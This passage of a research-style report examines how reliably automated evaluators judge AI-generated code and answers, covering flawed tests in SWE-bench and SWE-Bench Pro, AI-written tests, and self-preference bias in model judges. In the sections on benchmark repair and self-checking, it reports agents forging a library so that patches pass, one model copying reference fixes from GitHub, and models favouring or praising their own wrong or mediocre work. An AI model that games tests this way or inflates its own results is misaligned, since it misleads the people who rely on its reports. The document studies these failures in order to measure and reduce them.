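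These limits apply to those models and exercises. A stronger model would solve more of the exercises on the first attempt and leave fewer hard tasks for later attempts. But the gap between ordinary and stricter tests persists. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) uses the same exercises and reports that about 10% of solutions passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

### Why weaker models have a lower ceiling

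Stroebl and colleagues found that several cheaper, weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. GPT-4o's first drafts were correct more often than the other models' drafts that had passed the tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong.

They suspected that weak models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. Iyengar's measurements point to a different explanation. On HumanEval, the tests accepted 31% of the wrong programs by GPT-4o but only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a weak model. Vicuna-7B's ceiling is low because it writes so few correct programs.

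(Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier result, but the two papers use "false positive rate" for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, which rises.)

Suppose a weak model gets a hard task right once in 1,000 drafts, and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs. About 15 wrong programs pass for every correct one, so 94% of the passing programs are wrong. Now suppose a stronger model gets the same task right 80% of the time. Even if the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, only 7% of its passing programs are wrong.

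A better generator can therefore make a loop more reliable even as the evaluator catches a smaller share of the mistakes. The strong model's wrong programs probably fail only in rare cases, which short test suites leave out. A team that upgrades its generator has to measure the false acceptance rate again, just as it would remeasure an answer checker's false rejection rate.

### How strict the evaluator should be

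For an evaluator that returns a score, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of correct drafts accepted, $1-r$, against the false acceptance rate, $a$, at every possible passing threshold. A threshold so high that nothing passes lies at the bottom left corner, and one so low that everything passes lies at the top right. Accepting drafts by coin toss gives a point on the diagonal between these corners. A point's vertical distance above the diagonal is the evaluator's J at that threshold.

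Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use the evaluator's ROC curve to compare two ways of resampling. Rejection sampling draws drafts until one scores above the threshold, while best-of-N draws N drafts and returns the highest-scoring one. They prove that on any given question the accuracy of both methods depends only on the generator's accuracy, $p$, and the shape of the curve.

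Rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of drafts, provided that the curve is concave, meaning that each time the threshold is loosened, the newly accepted drafts are a worse mixture than the previous additions. Best-of-N generates all N drafts even if the first is excellent. But rejection sampling is harder to run in parallel, and nobody knows in advance how many drafts it will need.

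With enough drafts, and ever stricter thresholds for rejection sampling, the difference vanishes. Both methods approach

$$\frac{mp}{mp + (1-p)}$$

where $m$ is the slope of the curve at its bottom left corner. It measures how many times more likely a correct draft is than a wrong one to get a top score. If some correct drafts score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

Strictness therefore matters more in resampling than J indicates. The much stricter evaluator from the earlier example has a low J and accepts 40% of correct drafts and 1% of wrong ones. If 20% of drafts are correct and each task gets up to ten attempts, it returns a correct answer on 55% of tasks and a wrong one on 5.5%. The more lenient evaluator returns a correct answer on 67% and a wrong one on 28%. The strict evaluator leaves 40% of tasks without an answer, and without a limit on attempts it would need an average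 of 11 drafts per task, compared with 4 for the lenient one.

A strict threshold can reduce the number of issues solved when an agent has very few attempts. Iyengar studied an agent that fixed real software issues and an AI judge that scored its patches. When the agent had only one attempt, requiring a score of 0.5 cut the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches. Iyengar's method for choosing thresholds used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one from four attempts on. The share of issues solved treats an unanswered issue as no worse than a wrong patch, so a team more concerned about wrong patches would need a stricter threshold.

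Results from a few attempts are a poor guide to results from many, so a team that plans to allow ten attempts needs to test its evaluator with ten. Dorner and colleagues prove that results with few attempts depend on the top right of the evaluator's ROC curve, that results with many depend on the bottom left, and that knowing the shape of one part is little help in predicting the other. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small judge and a large one gave the same accuracy with few attempts, but their accuracy diverged as the number grew.

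### Scoring unfinished work

Some systems use the evaluator before a draft is complete. In verifier-guided search, the generator writes several versions of the first step of a solution. The evaluator scores them, the system drops those with low scores, and the generator continues from the rest.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided search with drawing complete solutions independently. It used two models with seven billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. In one GSM8K test, guided search was more than 20 points ahead with one solution per problem but had fallen behind by 16 solutions. On MATH, one version of the search fell behind at 4 solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32.

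The main cause was that the evaluator gave low scores to every partial solution that could have led to the right answer, so the system dropped them all. Ordinary resampling can recover from a false rejection by drawing another draft, but here one false rejection removes every solution that would have continued from that step. The loss was greatest on hard problems, where few partial solutions are good. With 32 solutions per problem, the same version of the search was 3 points behind on the easiest MATH problems and 24 points behind on the hardest.

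The comparison somewhat favours independent drawing, because Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the solutions was correct, while a real loop still has to pick out the correct one. Guided search can also be made more robust to errors in the scores. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves this for a method that sometimes goes back and tries a different step.

### How far stronger tests raise the ceiling

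Better tests can raise the ceiling by lowering the false acceptance rate. Software tests usually give a pass or fail, with no threshold to adjust, but a developer can make the suite stricter by adding tests.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that adding machine-generated tests to a set of programming problems reduced the mean false acceptance rate from 8.27% to 2.11%. If the false rejection rate stayed the same, this would reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 26% to 8% in the example where 20% of drafts are correct. On harder tasks, where only 2% of drafts were correct, slightly more than half of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

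Other measurements from 2026 are also low. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) estimates that its tests have a false-positive rate of 1.85%, counting patches that passed but were functionally wrong. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for bugs in 20,375 programs that the programming contest site AtCoder had officially accepted, and confirmed that 589 (2.9%) were wrong. Because this rate is a share of accepted programs, it depends on the contestants' skill as well as on the tests.

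Extra tests can also reject correct work. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, the generated tests lowered the pass rate of supposedly correct solutions on 134 of 257 problems. Some of these tests had found real bugs, while others were too strict. Even the reference checks have such faults. Stroebl and colleagues excluded 28 MBPP tasks because the extended tests rejected every program that had passed the original ones, mostly due to a bug in how the tests compared large numbers.

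Better tests don't produce correct drafts either. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe Opad, a tool that checks patches for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches, but adding it to the repair tool SPR helped SPR correctly repair only one more bug.

Most of these results rely on tests that people wrote or that researchers checked against known solutions. A loop on a new task often has neither, so an AI model writes the tests as well. In one experiment that Wu, Feng and colleagues review, models wrote patches for real software issues and a separate system generated the tests. Of the patches that passed, 21.8% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.0% of those by GPT-4o failed tests that the loop had not seen. (Those withheld tests are imperfect too, as audits of SWE-bench have found.)

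Newer models write better tests, but their tests still miss many bugs. *QTestBench* (2026) evaluated model-written tests for quantum computing programs. Claude Opus 4.6's tests accepted 88% of correct code and caught 80% to 83% of bugs, while Gemini 3 Pro's accepted 96% and caught 67%. If 20% of drafts were correct, nearly half of the programs that passed Claude's tests would be wrong, as would more than half of those that passed Gemini's.

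With weaker models, false rejection can be the larger problem. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model wrote 164 test suites, and only about a fifth accepted a solution known to be correct. Fifteen crashed, and 115 ran normally but expected the wrong output. A suite that expects the wrong output also rejects nearly all wrong code, so a team that tried it only on buggy programs would think it excellent. Running each suite on a known correct solution before using it exposes the fault. In the same paper, this check separated suites that rejected at most 5% of correct code from suites that rejected between 58% and 92%.

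## Hidden tests in SWE-bench, checked by engineers

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, takes each task's tests from the project that fixed the bug, so at least one correct solution, the project's own fix, passes them. Engineers have since found that many of these tests reject other correct fixes, and that some accept fixes that don't work.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each task is based on an issue, a problem report that developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects resolved with a pull request containing a fix and tests. The agent gets the issue and the old code, but not the tests, and writes a patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the project's fix, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so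 they check whether the patch breaks anything else. The patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test in both sets.

The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, not every possible fix. In an issue for pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, a user asked for class diagrams to show the types that programmers had declared. The project's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. The issue never mentions that name, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but uses a different function name fails with an import error before any test checks a diagram.

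The opposite error occurred in SymPy, an algebra library. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy rejected ordinary points because it wrongly treated their coordinates as imaginary. One agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) explains that the patch passed because no test included such a point. GenProg's patches had often passed in much the same way, by removing whatever caused the failure.

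SWE-bench makes this error more likely by running only the test files that the pull request changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests on the passing patches of three agents, 7.8% of the patches failed. They also had a language model write tests comparing each patch with the project's fix, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. Different behavior can still be correct, but 28.6% of a sample of 77 such patches were certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

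Stricter tests reject a larger share of passing patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model write plausible but wrong versions of each fix, then write tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8% of 11,041 passing patches from thirty agents and cut the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers tried to remove tests that depended on details of the project's own fix, but some rejections may still be mistaken.

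A test can also run the right code and miss the fault. One Django issue asked for `flush` on an output object to send waiting text immediately. The official test writes text, calls `flush`, writes again, and then checks whether a flush reached the underlying output at any point. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a patch that passed this test by flushing after every write, even though `flush` itself still did nothing. The patch also crashed on outputs that can't flush, which had worked before.

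### The problems that models kept failing

OpenAI knew early on that SWE-bench's tests rejected some correct solutions. In 2024 it had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers labeled each task, and the most severe label was used. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, and the screening removed 68.3% overall. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

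By early 2026 the best score on those 500 had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 cases the tests accepted only a particular implementation, as in the pylint example. In another 26 they checked for features that the description didn't mention. For one of these, the pull request had fixed three issues but the task described only one. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

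The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which a model had kept failing, and not to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A test that rejects correct work can make a model keep failing, so such tests were likely more common among the audited problems than in the rest of the benchmark.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers audited SWE-Gym, a training collection whose tasks also come from GitHub issues and pull requests. AI agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue, and the researchers counted a task as flawed only if its tests rejected a fix that AI reviewers considered reasonable. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Two of the researchers, working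 blind, both agreed with the AI reviewers on 33 of 45 test conditions the reviewers had flagged. If SWE-bench Verified is similar, the other 362 problems contain some flawed tests, but at a much lower rate than 59.4%.

The choice of problems also made it harder to find tests that accept wrong patches, because a problem with such tests looks solved and would rarely have been among the 138.

Some models pass unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning contained the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, so its training data probably included the real fix or its release notes. Passing such a test is stronger evidence of memory than of skill. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting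 scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI maintains, has longer tasks and adds human-written requirements to each issue. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents and human engineers then reviewed those tasks separately.

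| | Agent review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Several passes by Codex agents, then a final judgement by a researcher | Five experienced software engineers per task |
| Evidence | The code, the tests (which the agents could run) and the models' attempts | The description, tests and reference fix first, then the filter's analysis |
| Broken tasks found | 200 (27.4% of 731) | 249 (34.1% of 731) |
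| Tasks with low-coverage tests | 4.1% of 731 | 9.4% of 731 |

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types: overly strict tests, descriptions that left out something the tests required, misleading descriptions, and low-coverage tests, which let incomplete work pass. The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. They differed most over low-coverage tests, which the agents found in about 30 tasks and the engineers in about 69.

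A likely reason is that an overly strict test produces a failed run with a sensible patch in it, which an agent can find and examine. With a low-coverage test, the run simply passes, so a reviewer has to imagine a wrong patch that would get through. For example, one task asked for a new cache (a store of recent results), but its tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

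Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both counts may be too low. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than five months after making it.

Models can pass some broken tasks. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would have scored 73% by the agents' count and 66% by the engineers'. The model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second. Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked access to the site, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks.

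### Repairing the tasks

For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. About half of these had faults in the grading software or the computing environment. Of the rest, 141 had tests that required something the task description never stated, and 34 had tests that checked too little.

The project's 23 engineers left the tests unchanged and corrected the descriptions. If a hidden test checked a behaviour that the reference fix added, the description had to state that behaviour, but not how to implement it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then wrote a solution from the corrected description alone. The team kept the corrected description only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

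In one task, a program had to list the applications on a Mac. If it couldn't read an application's name, the old instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", while the test expected "Sample". No agent had solved the task, but all five systems did once the description said to drop the ".app" ending. The engineers corrected the descriptions of 18 tasks that every earlier system had failed. The leading systems all solved 15 of them, so they could write the code once they were told what the tests required.

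The best system now passes the hidden tests on 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. The share of its patches that are correct could be lower, because the engineers almost never added tests. They discarded 33 tasks with weak tests and left the hidden tests of the others nearly unchanged.

Dan and colleagues also found a fault that can affect any loop in which the generator works on the machine that later runs the tests. The original benchmark graded each patch in the agent's own workspace. An agent that changed no source code could have replaced Python with a script that printed "PASSED" and received full marks. Some agents took a milder shortcut, forging a software library they couldn't download, and their patches passed. These patches failed when the researchers applied them to a fresh copy of the project and ran the tests.

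### What Datacurve's percentages measure

In May 2026 the startup Datacurve measured how often SWE-Bench Pro's original tests misjudged patches. It drew 30 tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used an AI judge to decide whether each of the roughly 900 patches solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, the tests accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

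These figures are shares of all the patches, not a false acceptance rate and a false rejection rate. VentureBeat also gives the overall error rate as 32%, which is the sum of the two. If they were rates among wrong patches and among correct patches, the overall rate would be a weighted average of them and could not exceed 24%, the larger of the two.

The rates defined earlier must therefore be higher. If $p$ is the share of patches that were correct,

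$$a = \frac{0.085}{1-p}, \qquad r = \frac{0.24}{p}$$

If half of the patches were correct, for example, the tests would accept 17% of wrong patches and reject 48% of correct ones, giving a J of 0.35. About a quarter of the accepted patches would be wrong.

Datacurve's figures call for some caution. It used an AI judge rather than an engineer as the reference check. The 900 patches came from only 30 tasks, so a single bad test could account for up to 30 errors. Datacurve also published the audit to launch its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported 0.3% wrong acceptances and 1.1% wrong rejections. But OpenAI's engineers and the repair team both found many overly strict tests in SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the high rejection figure more believable.

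DeepSWE's tests have more gaps than the 0.3% figure suggests. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) removed one block of changes at a time from DeepSWE's reference fixes. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of the incomplete patches still got full marks. Both results can be right, because Datacurve counted how often agents' patches got through a gap in the tests, while *Veritas* checked whether a gap existed. A loop that makes many attempts at each task is more likely to find a gap.

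Reviewers who start from failed runs therefore find tests that are too strict, while researchers who build broken patches find tests that are too lenient. Zhang, Xu and colleagues looked for both kinds in SWE-Gym and found many of each. Of the tasks they judged, 55% had a test that rejected a correct fix. Among the tasks that passed that check, they found that at least 26% of the distinct patches that passed the tests were wrong. They confirmed each error by running a counterexample.

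### Tests written by AI agents

Most tasks outside a benchmark come without tests, so a loop's designer may ask a coding agent to write some. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Seven coding agents, all running the open-weight model GLM-5.2, wrote a checking program for each of 33 tasks, using the task description and starting files but no solution. The researchers then ran the programs on the benchmark's reference solutions.

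The programs accepted between 30% and 42% of the reference solutions. Veritas, the researchers' system for writing such checks, reached 45%. Claude Code, one of the seven agents, reached 52% with Veritas's additions, the only result above half. These figures count a missing verdict as wrong, which explains part of the shortfall. But Veritas's programs failed to give a verdict on only 7 of 189 pieces of work, so they must have rejected at least 11 of the 33 reference solutions.

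The same Veritas programs correctly rejected an untouched starting state on 97% of tasks and rejected 89% of the solutions that the researchers had cut short or corrupted.

An agent that writes a checking program without a solution has to guess some of the answer, and each guess can make the program reject correct work. If ten independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of correct drafts, together they reject about 40%. Veritas therefore instructs the agent to test outcomes instead of implementation details, and to make each check as loose as possible while still distinguishing correct work from incorrect work. On a set of simulated customer-service tasks, removing those instructions led the agent to write more checks and reject more correct work. Agreement with the official verdicts fell from 0.79 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

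A stronger model did not solve the problem. Agreement on Terminal-Bench was lower with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than with GLM-5.2, though that measure also counts missing verdicts as errors.

### What a false rejection does in a loop

A false rejection lowers a model's benchmark score by one point, but in a loop it sends working code back for revision. Some of these rejections do little harm if the generator can see the test's output. For example, if the error message shows that `get_annotation` is missing, the generator can add it, and the loop takes one extra round.

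A test that requires the wrong behaviour does more damage, because the generator can pass it only by changing code that already did what the user asked. In a task from the Moto project audited by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, for example, the test required a second feature that the issue never mentioned. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 did what the issue asked and failed, and the only attempt that passed went beyond the request.

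Resampling often can't get around a test that demands an unstated name, because the test rejects every correct draft without that name. The resampling formulas assume that each correct draft is accepted or rejected independently. Suppose an evaluator rejects half of all correct drafts. If the rejections are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five correct drafts passes. If instead half of the tasks have a test that no ordinary correct draft can pass, five correct drafts still succeed on only half of the tasks. On the others, the loop runs until it reaches its limit or accepts a wrong draft.

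When the loop is part of training, the model learns from these rejections. In one task from pandas, a data-analysis library, the model had to add a warning about an outdated kind of input. The issue didn't give the wording, but the hidden test required the project's exact text. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two matched the project's sentence and passed, while four failed only because of their wording, so training rewarded the model for matching a sentence it had not been shown. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained the same small model on audited tasks and, separately, on the original ones. Its scores on two other benchmarks were 2.4 and 2.7 points higher with the audited tasks. Simply dropping the tasks that the model never solved brought no such gain. This kept flawed tasks that it sometimes solved and removed hard tasks with sound tests, and the researchers could not tell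 which mattered more.

A better task description often fixes the problem. On another Moto task, the model failed all eight attempts. When the researchers added one sentence stating the missing requirement, it passed seven of eight. If a model keeps failing a task, the task's designer can check the tests for an unstated requirement before running more attempts.

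## AI models that check their own work, and separate models that check it for them

Many drafts have no answer key or tests to check them against. The easiest evaluator to use is then the model that wrote the draft, which a developer can ask whether its answer is right. This works well when checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, anyone can check a solution to an equation by substituting it back in. For many other questions, the model has to solve the problem again to check its answer, and it can repeat its mistake.

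### Six small models marking their own answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested self-checking on questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or where an abnormality lies. They used five public question sets and six open-weight vision-language models, which take images as well as text. After each model answered the questions, the researchers started a new conversation with no record of the first, gave the same model the image, the question and the proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. To establish whether it was correct, they had an AI model judge whether it meant the same thing as the answer stored with the question. A human expert agreed with this comparison on 98 of 100 sampled answers.

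On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The paper's per-model results imply that they accepted about 81% of their correct ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, was only about 0.10. In a later part of the experiment, about 41% of the models' first answers were correct. At these rates, 55% of accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 59% of all answers, so a user learns almost nothing from an acceptance.

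The false acceptance rate depends heavily on the subject. When Jin and colleagues compared five models on samples of medical and everyday images, the rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on the medical ones.

### Separating self-preference from leniency

A model with a high false acceptance rate could be lenient towards all models' answers, including its own. To test whether the six models favoured their own mistakes, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from them and had every model judge all of the answers without being told which model had written each one.

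The results form a grid with a row for each evaluator and a column for each generator. A lenient evaluator raises acceptances across its row, and a generator whose mistakes look plausible raises them down its column. Self-preference appears as extra acceptances in the six cells where the evaluator and the generator are the same model. Every answer in the grid is wrong, so better answers can't explain those extra acceptances.

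The researchers separated these effects with a regression, which in simplified form is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \text{leniency}_v + \text{plausibility}_g + s_v\,[v=g] + \text{dataset and question effects}$$

Here $v$ is the evaluator and $g$ is the generator. The bracket equals 1 when they are the same model and 0 otherwise, so $e^{s_v}$ is the factor by which the odds of acceptance rise when a model judges its own mistake. This odds ratio ranged from 2.32 to 8.53 across the six models. An evaluator that accepted half of another model's wrong answers would accept 70% of its own equally plausible ones at a ratio of 2.32, and 90% at a ratio of 8.53.

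In a smaller experiment with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the models favoured their own answers whether they were correct or wrong. On average, the preference was 7 points stronger for wrong answers, but the difference ranged from 26 points stronger for one model to 7 points weaker for another. The evidence that self-preference is stronger for wrong answers is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it exists.

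### What happened when the verdicts became feedback

Jin and colleagues also ran a five-turn loop in which each model received its own verdict and explanation before answering again. Depending on the question set, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the answers that were wrong at the start ended up wrong but accepted by the model. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the loop also turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

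One possible cause is that a model tends to agree with whatever answer it sees. The researchers found some evidence of this in Phi-4, one of the six models. They took 68 cases in which it had accepted a "yes" or a "no" and showed it the opposite answer to the same question. In 63 of them, it accepted that answer too.

Hiding the proposed answer didn't solve the problem. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. Only about 8% of the new answers were correct. Hiding the answer prevents the model from just agreeing with it, but the model, image and question are still the same, so whatever caused the model to misread the scan can do so again. As an evaluator, this method accepted about 90% of wrong answers, which is worse than asking the model for a verdict.

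The models did better when they had a fact that could settle the question. In one test, they had to check whether a marked box lay in, say, the left or right half of an image. They gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts with no help, 44% when the researchers supplied the box's vertical position, and 57% when they supplied its horizontal position. Extra information helped only if it distinguished the proposed answer from the alternative. (The last figure is still poor, since the horizontal position gives the answer away.)

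### A repair that looks for one deciding fact

Jin and colleagues propose a fix, MirageCheck, that tries to obtain such a fact from the image. It re-examines only answers that the model has already accepted, such as one that places an abnormality in the left lung.

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its earlier answer, and this time says the right lung.
2. It turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which lung contains the abnormality.
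3. In a fresh context, it looks at the image with only that question and writes down what it sees.
4. It matches this observation to one of the two answers, without knowing which was the original. The acceptance stands only if the observation supports the original answer.

MirageCheck reduced false acceptance from 71.0% to about 45%, 14.6 points lower than the strongest competing method. (One table in the paper gives 39.5%, but the per-model results and the headline figures fit 45%.) The false rejection rate rose from about 19% to 36%, so J only increased from 0.10 to 0.20. Much of this drop in false acceptance came from accepting fewer answers overall, whether right or wrong. In the five-turn loop, accuracy with MirageCheck stayed at about 41%, so it prevented the loop from lowering accuracy but didn't correct many answers. It also needed about nine model calls per answer.

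### Self-preference in frontier models

The six medical models have only about four to eight billion parameters, and frontier models are much better judges. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 177 programming problems. Each model wrote programs and then judged whether its own and other models' programs passed each test. Running the tests gave the true result.

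GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts right, but it was 20 times as likely to accept a failure in its own programs as in programs by unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. A judge as accurate as GPT-5 rarely accepts other models' failures, so its false acceptance rate can be low even with a ratio of 20.

Part of GPT-5's ratio probably reflects how hard its mistakes are to spot. Another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120B, was 9 times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models, but only 6 times as likely to pass its own. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges got them right. In the three groups with data for GPT-5, its ratio was still between 7 and 15. The effect also depends on the task. On simple instructions such as "no commas", GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, with a margin of error that included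 no preference.

For newer models, the available figures are rankings instead of acceptance rates. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked about patient care. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the models' names hidden. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

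Comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks other judges give that answer avoids treating a model as biased just because its answers are good. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals', but the other judges usually ranked them near the top too, and its self-preference by this measure was 0.97 places. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that models and other judges rank the models' answers differently, but not whose rankings are right.

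A model that ranks its own answers highly doesn't always score them leniently. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Terra might therefore judge its own work harshly in a loop that accepts every draft above a fixed score, but it would favour its own work in a loop that picks the best of several drafts by different models.

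Frontier models that judge images can show the same preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, a 2026 paper on vision-language judges, reports a relatively strong preference in Gemini 2.5 Pro and a relatively weak one in GPT-4o.

### A new conversation or a different model

A developer can remove one source of bias by moving the check to a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate them from 0 to 10. In a fresh context, models rated a patch that passed the tests above one that failed about 99% of the time. That share fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in its next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote the patch and the rating in a single reply. The ratings rose most for wrong patches. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect by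 itself.

A fresh context is easy to set up and worth using, but the medical models already had one and still favoured their own mistakes. Using a different model as the evaluator can help more. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems. They measured how much more accurate a generator would become if it kept resampling until the evaluator accepted an answer, which is the precision ceiling minus the generator's unaided accuracy. The gain was largest when the evaluator came from a different model family, smaller when it was another model from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself.

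Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own families, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that self-checking gains little because recent reasoning models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but in 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

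### Anthropic's separate evaluator

A separate evaluator can also be a second copy of the same model with different instructions and tools. Prithvi Rajasekaran, who built the application-building loop described earlier, used Claude as both generator and evaluator. In his March 2026 account for Anthropic, he writes that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. Separating the two roles did not remove this leniency, but he found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

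For web pages, he replaced the question of whether a design was beautiful with four criteria: coherence, originality, technical craft and ease of use. Claude already did well on craft and ease of use, so he gave the other two more weight. He also showed the evaluator examples with detailed scores, which brought its judgements closer to his own and reduced drift between rounds. For whole applications, he spent several rounds reading the evaluator's logs, looking for verdicts he disagreed with and rewriting its instructions.

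The application evaluator had two other advantages over a model that only rereads its answer. Before each stage of work, it set test criteria with the generator, including 27 for one stage. It then operated the finished application in a web browser, as a user would.

In a program for making retro video games, the evaluator found that a tool meant to fill a rectangle placed tiles only where the user began and ended the drag. The code contained a function for filling rectangles, but nothing triggered it, so someone reading the code could easily have thought the feature worked. The evaluator also found that users could not reorder animation frames, because the server read the word "reorder" as a frame number. In a later music program, it reported that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound.

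The evaluator missed small layout faults, awkward controls and bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly. When Rajasekaran played a game in the finished game maker, his character overlapped a platform after jumping onto it, and a wall too high to jump left him stuck. The evaluator could not judge how the music program's output sounded, because Claude can't hear.

A single agent built a game maker in 20 minutes for $9, but its games did not respond to the controls. The full system took six hours and $200, and its games were playable. The music program, which Rajasekaran built later with a newer model and a simpler system, took about four hours and $124. In the simpler system, the evaluator checked the work only at the end of a build. He found that the evaluator was no longer needed for tasks the newer model handled well alone, but it still caught missing features in harder ones.

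The times and costs are measurements, but the claims about the evaluator's reliability rest on Rajasekaran's observations. Anthropic gives no false acceptance or false rejection rate, and the person who judged the evaluator's improvement had also tuned it to match his taste. The game-maker comparison used only one run of each system. The more expensive run also had a planning agent that expanded the request into 16 features, so the evaluator may account for only part of the difference. Rajasekaran's account is good evidence that an evaluator with a browser can find serious faults, but it doesn't show how many faults remain after the evaluator accepts the work.

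### Length, order and style

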